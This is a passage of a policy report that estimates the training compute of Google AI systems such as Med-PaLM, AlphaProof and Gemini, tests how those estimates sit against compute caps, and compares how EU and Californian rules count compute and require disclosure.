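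| System | Base model | Training compute (FLOP) | Method | Confidence | 10^23 | 10^24 | 10^25 | 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Med-PaLM | PaLM | 2.5 × 10^24 | Published parameters and tokens | High | Above | Above | Below | Below |
| Med-PaLM 2 | PaLM 2, assumed to be the largest version | 7.3 × 10^24 | Leaked parameters and tokens | Medium | Above | Above | Probably below | Below |
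| AlphaProof | The prover | 3.3 × 10^23 to 2.7 × 10^24 | Second-hand token counts and TPU-days | Low | Above | Undetermined | Below | Below |
| AlphaProof | The translator, reportedly Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.6 × 10^25 | Benchmark scores | Low | Above | Above | Probably above | Below |
| AlphaEvolve | Gemini 2.0 Pro, used with 2.0 Flash | 10^25 to 9 × 10^26 | Scores and guesses about hardware | Very low | Above | Above | Probably above | Undetermined |
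| AI co-scientist | Gemini 2.0, variant unknown | 10^24 to 9 × 10^26 | As for AlphaEvolve, plus a guess at Flash's size | Very low | Above | Probably above | Undetermined | Undetermined |

PaLM is 2.5 times over the 10^24 cap, but the partly trained copy that matched it on language tasks was only about 10% over.

For Med-PaLM 2, the verdict at 10^24 depends on the assumption that Google used the largest version of PaLM 2.

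The AlphaEvolve row covers the system as Google built it. A cap at 10^25 might still have allowed a version that ran only on Gemini 2.0 Flash. The AI co-scientist row is the least certain in the table because that system may have used only Flash from the start.

### How much error the verdicts can absorb

If an estimate is far enough from a cap, it can be wrong by a factor of three or ten without changing whether the model is above or below that cap. The next table applies errors of both sizes, in either direction, to the four models with a usable central estimate. The prover's central estimate is 5.4 × 10^23 FLOP, the logarithmic midpoint of the range for TPU v4 chips.

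| Model | Verdicts that survive a tenfold error | Verdicts that survive only a threefold error | Verdicts that survive neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | 10^23, 10^26 | 10^25 | 10^24 |
| PaLM 2 | 10^23, 10^26 | 10^24 | 10^25 |
| AlphaProof's prover | 10^25, 10^26 | 10^23 | 10^24 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 10^23, 10^24 | 10^26 | 10^25 |

Each model has two verdicts in the first group and one in each of the others. This pattern comes from the spacing of the caps, so it is a poor guide to the quality of the evidence. Because the levels are a factor of ten apart, any estimate between two of them is within a factor of √10, or about 3.2, of the nearer one. A threefold error therefore almost always puts one verdict in doubt, and a tenfold error puts two in doubt.

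A model's distance from the nearest cap is best compared with the realistic error in that model's estimate. PaLM fails the threefold test at 10^24 only because the test ignores where the estimate came from. Google published PaLM's parameter and token counts, and their product would have to be 2.5 times too high for PaLM to fall below the cap, which would require a serious mistake in Google's own papers.

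The placement of the other three models is less certain. PaLM 2 would reach 10^25 FLOP if its compute were only 36% higher than estimated. The estimate for the prover falls above or below 10^24 FLOP depending on which of two TPU generations is assumed. The estimate for Gemini 1.5 Pro differs from 10^25 FLOP by less than the average error of Epoch AI's benchmark-based estimates.

The estimates put PaLM 2 below the 10^25 cap and Gemini 1.5 Pro above it. An error could change these results only if PaLM 2's compute was underestimated or Gemini 1.5 Pro's was overestimated.

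Gemini 2.0 Pro has no central estimate to test, and the missing facts matter because two of the hardware scenarios put the model on opposite sides of 10^26 FLOP. If Google trained it on four pods of v5p chips for 100 days, the total was 5.7 × 10^25 FLOP. The model would then still be above 10^25 if that total were three times too high, but not if it were ten times too high. It would be above 10^26 if the total were too low by either factor. With the forum analyst's lower figure of 6 × 10^26 FLOP, the model would still be above 10^25 after a tenfold error and above 10^26 after a threefold one.

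### How counting rules change the verdict on AlphaProof

Med-PaLM falls on the same side of each cap under any of the published counting rules, because the stages after pretraining added so little compute. AlphaProof's result depends on the rule, because its pretraining, reinforcement learning and translator all used enough compute to affect it, and the rules count them differently.

California's law, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), explicitly counts reinforcement learning toward its compute threshold. It counts both integer and floating-point operations, so a developer could not avoid the threshold by switching number formats. It doesn't mention synthetic data, which is training data generated by another model, or the compute used to train that other model.

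Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a provider working out whether a model exceeds 10^25 FLOP should count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, including the compute used to generate unpublished synthetic data. If a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100.

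For AlphaProof, this rule covers all 100,000 TPU-days that Gemini reportedly used to translate problems into Lean, even if Google discarded most of the translations. It does not seem to cover Gemini's training. The guidelines add another model's training compute when the developer reuses that model's weights, and the prover contains none of Gemini's weights. They also exempt the training of a "parent" model in distillation and of auxiliary models such as reward models, which score another model's output during reinforcement learning. They don't mention translators, but a translator is more like these exempt models than like a model whose weights a developer reuses.

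The table applies the different rules to AlphaProof. The estimates are ranges because the chip type and utilization are unknown, and the last row assumes that the translator was Gemini 1.5 Pro.

| Counting rule | What it includes | Total (FLOP) | 10^23 | 10^24 | 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | The prover's pretraining | 1.35 × 10^23 | Barely above | Below | Below |
| California's SB 53 | Also reinforcement learning | 3.3 × 10^23 to 2.7 × 10^24 | Above | Undetermined | Below |
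| European Commission, for the 10^25 threshold | Also running the translator | 5.6 × 10^23 to 5.8 × 10^24 | Above | Undetermined | Below |
| Aguirre's proposal | Also training the translator | 1.6 × 10^25 to 2.2 × 10^25 | Above | Above | Probably above |

All of these totals are below 10^26. Even if Gemini 1.5 Pro's compute was at the top of its error range, the broadest rule would give about 8.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

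The choice of rule matters most at 10^24 FLOP, the level of MIRI's proposed ban. A rule that counted only pretraining would put the prover at about a seventh of the cap. If reinforcement learning also counts, whether the prover exceeds the cap depends on the hardware. With TPU v4 chips at 40% utilization, for example, the prover's own training comes to 9.0 × 10^23 FLOP, just under the cap, but running the translator raises the total to 1.8 × 10^24. With TPU v6e chips at 10% utilization, the prover's own training is also under the cap, and adding the translator again puts the total over it.

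The exemption for public data could also decide such a case. If Google had published its 80 million Lean statements, the Commission's method would have excluded the compute used to write them, even though the prover would have learned as much from them. The Commission exempts public data because a developer may be unable to tell published synthetic data from other material on the web. But a developer close to a strict cap would have an incentive to publish data just to lower its total.

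AlphaProof's training on individual problems is harder to classify. The Act's recitals describe cumulative compute as the compute a developer uses to improve a model "prior to deployment", which seems to exclude this training. Yet the Commission treats a provider's later development of a model, even after release, as part of the same model's lifecycle, and tells providers to keep monitoring the total. If Google had to add the training on all 244 test problems, the Commission's count would rise to between 8.5 × 10^23 and 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP. The top of that range is 3% below 10^25.

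### The 10^23 threshold and specialised models

The Commission uses a narrower definition of training compute for its 10^23 threshold. For a model without systemic risk, it counts only the compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". Running the translator would not count. It's unclear whether the prover's search for proofs would, because the search produces the examples the prover learns from but does not change any parameters.

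If the search doesn't count, the total probably excludes most of the prover's reinforcement learning and is not much more than the 1.35 × 10^23 FLOP of pretraining. An error of 30%, the most the Commission allows in a provider's own estimate, could put the true figure at 9.5 × 10^22, just below the 10^23 line.

The European and Californian rules would probably not cover the prover. The Commission excludes narrow models, such as one trained only to play chess, whatever their compute. The prover writes Lean code, which the Commission counts as text, so it meets the numerical test for a model that generates language. But it should still be excluded because it does only one kind of task. California's law applies only to foundation models, which it defines as trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to many distinct tasks.

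A cap that used these definitions would not restrict the prover at any level and would affect AlphaProof only through Gemini. A cap on all training, like MIRI's at 10^24, would not have this gap, although MIRI would allow case-by-case exceptions for safe activities.

### Fine-tuning, distillation and recomputation

The counting rules matter less for the other systems, with one exception. Fine-tuning added far too little compute to move either version of Med-PaLM across a cap.

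Duties under European law also depend on who did the fine-tuning. Google trained both the base models and the medical versions, and the European Commission treats a provider's own later work as development of the same model. If a hospital had adapted PaLM 2 instead, it would not normally have taken on a provider's duties. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, whoever modifies a model takes on those duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For PaLM 2, a third would be about 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, some 1,200 times the estimate for the medical fine-tuning.

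When Epoch AI counts models above a threshold, it similarly groups a model with any versions that developers later post-trained from it, so DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 count as one. By that convention, PaLM and Med-PaLM are one model above 10^24 FLOP, whereas a regulator that counted each released version would find two.

Gemini 2.0 Flash is the exception, because whether it met a cap at 10^25 could depend on how regulators read the Commission's guidelines. If Google distilled Flash from a larger model, the Commission would leave out the compute used to train that teacher. The guidelines don't specify whether the compute used to generate the teacher's predictions counts. It could count, either because it contributed to Flash's capabilities or because the predictions qualify as non-public synthetic data.

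The Commission does not count operations used to recompute activations to save memory, so PaLM's total for legal purposes would be 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP rather than the 3.2 × 10^24 that the chips performed. It also counts operations equally regardless of numerical precision, unlike MIRI's rule.

### Who could know the true figures

Google knows how much compute it used, or could work it out from its training logs. The EU's AI Office has the clearest legal right to the figures. Under Article 53 of the AI Act, a provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office on request. According to the European Commission, the contents required by Annex XI include the model's architecture, training process and data, computational resources and energy consumption.

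Article 52 requires a provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks after a model's training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP or the provider learns that it will. Because providers have to reserve chips well in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main training run begins and to give notice then if the estimate exceeds the threshold. The notification should give the compute to two significant figures and explain how the provider estimated it.

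A number like that would resolve much of the uncertainty in the table, even with the permitted error of 30%. If Google reported 7.3 × 10^24 FLOP for PaLM 2, the true figure would be at most 9.5 × 10^24, which is below the threshold. If it reported 1.58 × 10^25 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, the true figure would be at least 1.1 × 10^25.

A provider that notifies the Commission does not always take on the extra duties. It can argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones despite its training compute, and the Commission will consider how far the model exceeds the threshold. This would matter for a model such as Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose estimated compute is only slightly above 10^25 FLOP. A cap with no such procedure would treat a model just over the threshold the same as one at ten times the threshold.

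The public sees very little of this. The Commission's FAQ lists only two duties under public transparency and copyright: a copyright policy and a summary of the training content. Companies that build products on a model get somewhat more, including its architecture and parameter count. A customer that received Gemini's parameter count would still need the number of training tokens to use the standard compute formula. The documentation that the FAQ describes for customers covers the type and origin of the training data but not the number of tokens.

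The Act also gives Google until 2 August 2027 to meet its obligations for Gemini 1.5 Pro and the Gemini 2.0 models, because providers get extra time for models they put on the European market before 2 August 2025. The Commission has been able to fine providers of newer models since 2 August 2026.

California requires even less disclosure of compute. According to the text of SB 53 that AGORA reproduces, transparency reports do not have to state training compute. Developers may also redact trade secrets, as long as they describe and justify the redaction and keep the full version for five years. A published report doesn't prove that a model exceeded the threshold either, because companies publish similar documents for smaller models.

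The legislature seems to have anticipated the problem. By 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the law's definitions, considering, among other things, whether outsiders can verify that a model is covered.

Google has not voluntarily disclosed the missing information. For its *Google Transparency Report*, part of an index that scores AI companies on disclosure, Stanford CRFM asked for the size of the training data to only one significant figure. Google replied, "We do not disclose this." It scored zero on that question and on disclosing the compute for its final training run.

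### What Google's public summary reveals

Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models*, dated 2 July 2026, covers one Gemini family, Gemini 3 Pro and the models based on it. When Google launched Gemini 3 in November 2025, it gave only a very brief description of the training data, which Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* criticized at the time.

The summary gives no exact token count. The Commission's form offers three bands for text: less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. *EU AI Act*, a website that compares the published summaries, lists Gemini 3 Pro in the top band.

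Google's summary gives neither Gemini 3 Pro's parameter count nor an upper limit for its text tokens, so the model can't be placed above or below 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP from the summary alone. By the standard formula, a model trained on exactly 10 trillion tokens would pass 10^25 FLOP at 167 billion active parameters and 10^26 at 1.67 trillion. With more tokens, it would pass them at smaller sizes. The text band also leaves out images, audio and video, which take compute to train on and which Google reports separately in numbers of images and hours of recording.

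The middle band would be even less informative for the older models. PaLM's 780 billion tokens and PaLM 2's leaked 3.6 trillion both fall within it. A model of PaLM's size trained on a number of tokens in that band could have used anywhere from 3.2 × 10^21 to 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP, a range that includes three of the four caps. The bands are so broad partly because the summary has a different purpose, which the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* describes as transparency about the data, including copyrighted material.

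Google states in its document that Gemini 3 Pro is not a modification or fine-tune of an earlier model, so under the counting rules the training compute of Gemini 2.5 should not carry over to it. Google also says that it used Gemini 3 models, and possibly internal ones, to generate synthetic training data. The Commission's rule would add the compute used to generate that data to the total, but Google does not indicate the amount.

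The summary describes Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash, both available in AlphaEvolve's commercial service, as "based on" Gemini 3 Pro. The Commission would count all of Gemini 3 Pro's training compute toward each model's total if Google started from Gemini 3 Pro's weights, but not if Google used distillation instead. The summary doesn't specify which method Google used, so an outsider can't tell how to calculate either total.

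*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), from the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin, argues that using one summary for a whole model family hides significant differences in how Google trained the models. Anthropic and Mistral publish separate summaries for models in the same family, and these often differ in important ways. The lab gave the Gemini 3 Pro summary a C+ for transparency and a C for usefulness, using the grading method from *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026).

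AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* lists 80 known summaries. The only other Google entries are for Gemma 4, an open-weight model whose summary is nearly the same as the one for Gemini 3 Pro, according to AIAL's *Gemma 4* page. The lab considers summaries for several newer Gemini models to be missing, including Gemini 3.7 Flash, which AlphaEvolve's customers can also choose. It lists none for Gemini 1.5 or 2.0, whose summaries are not due until August 2027.
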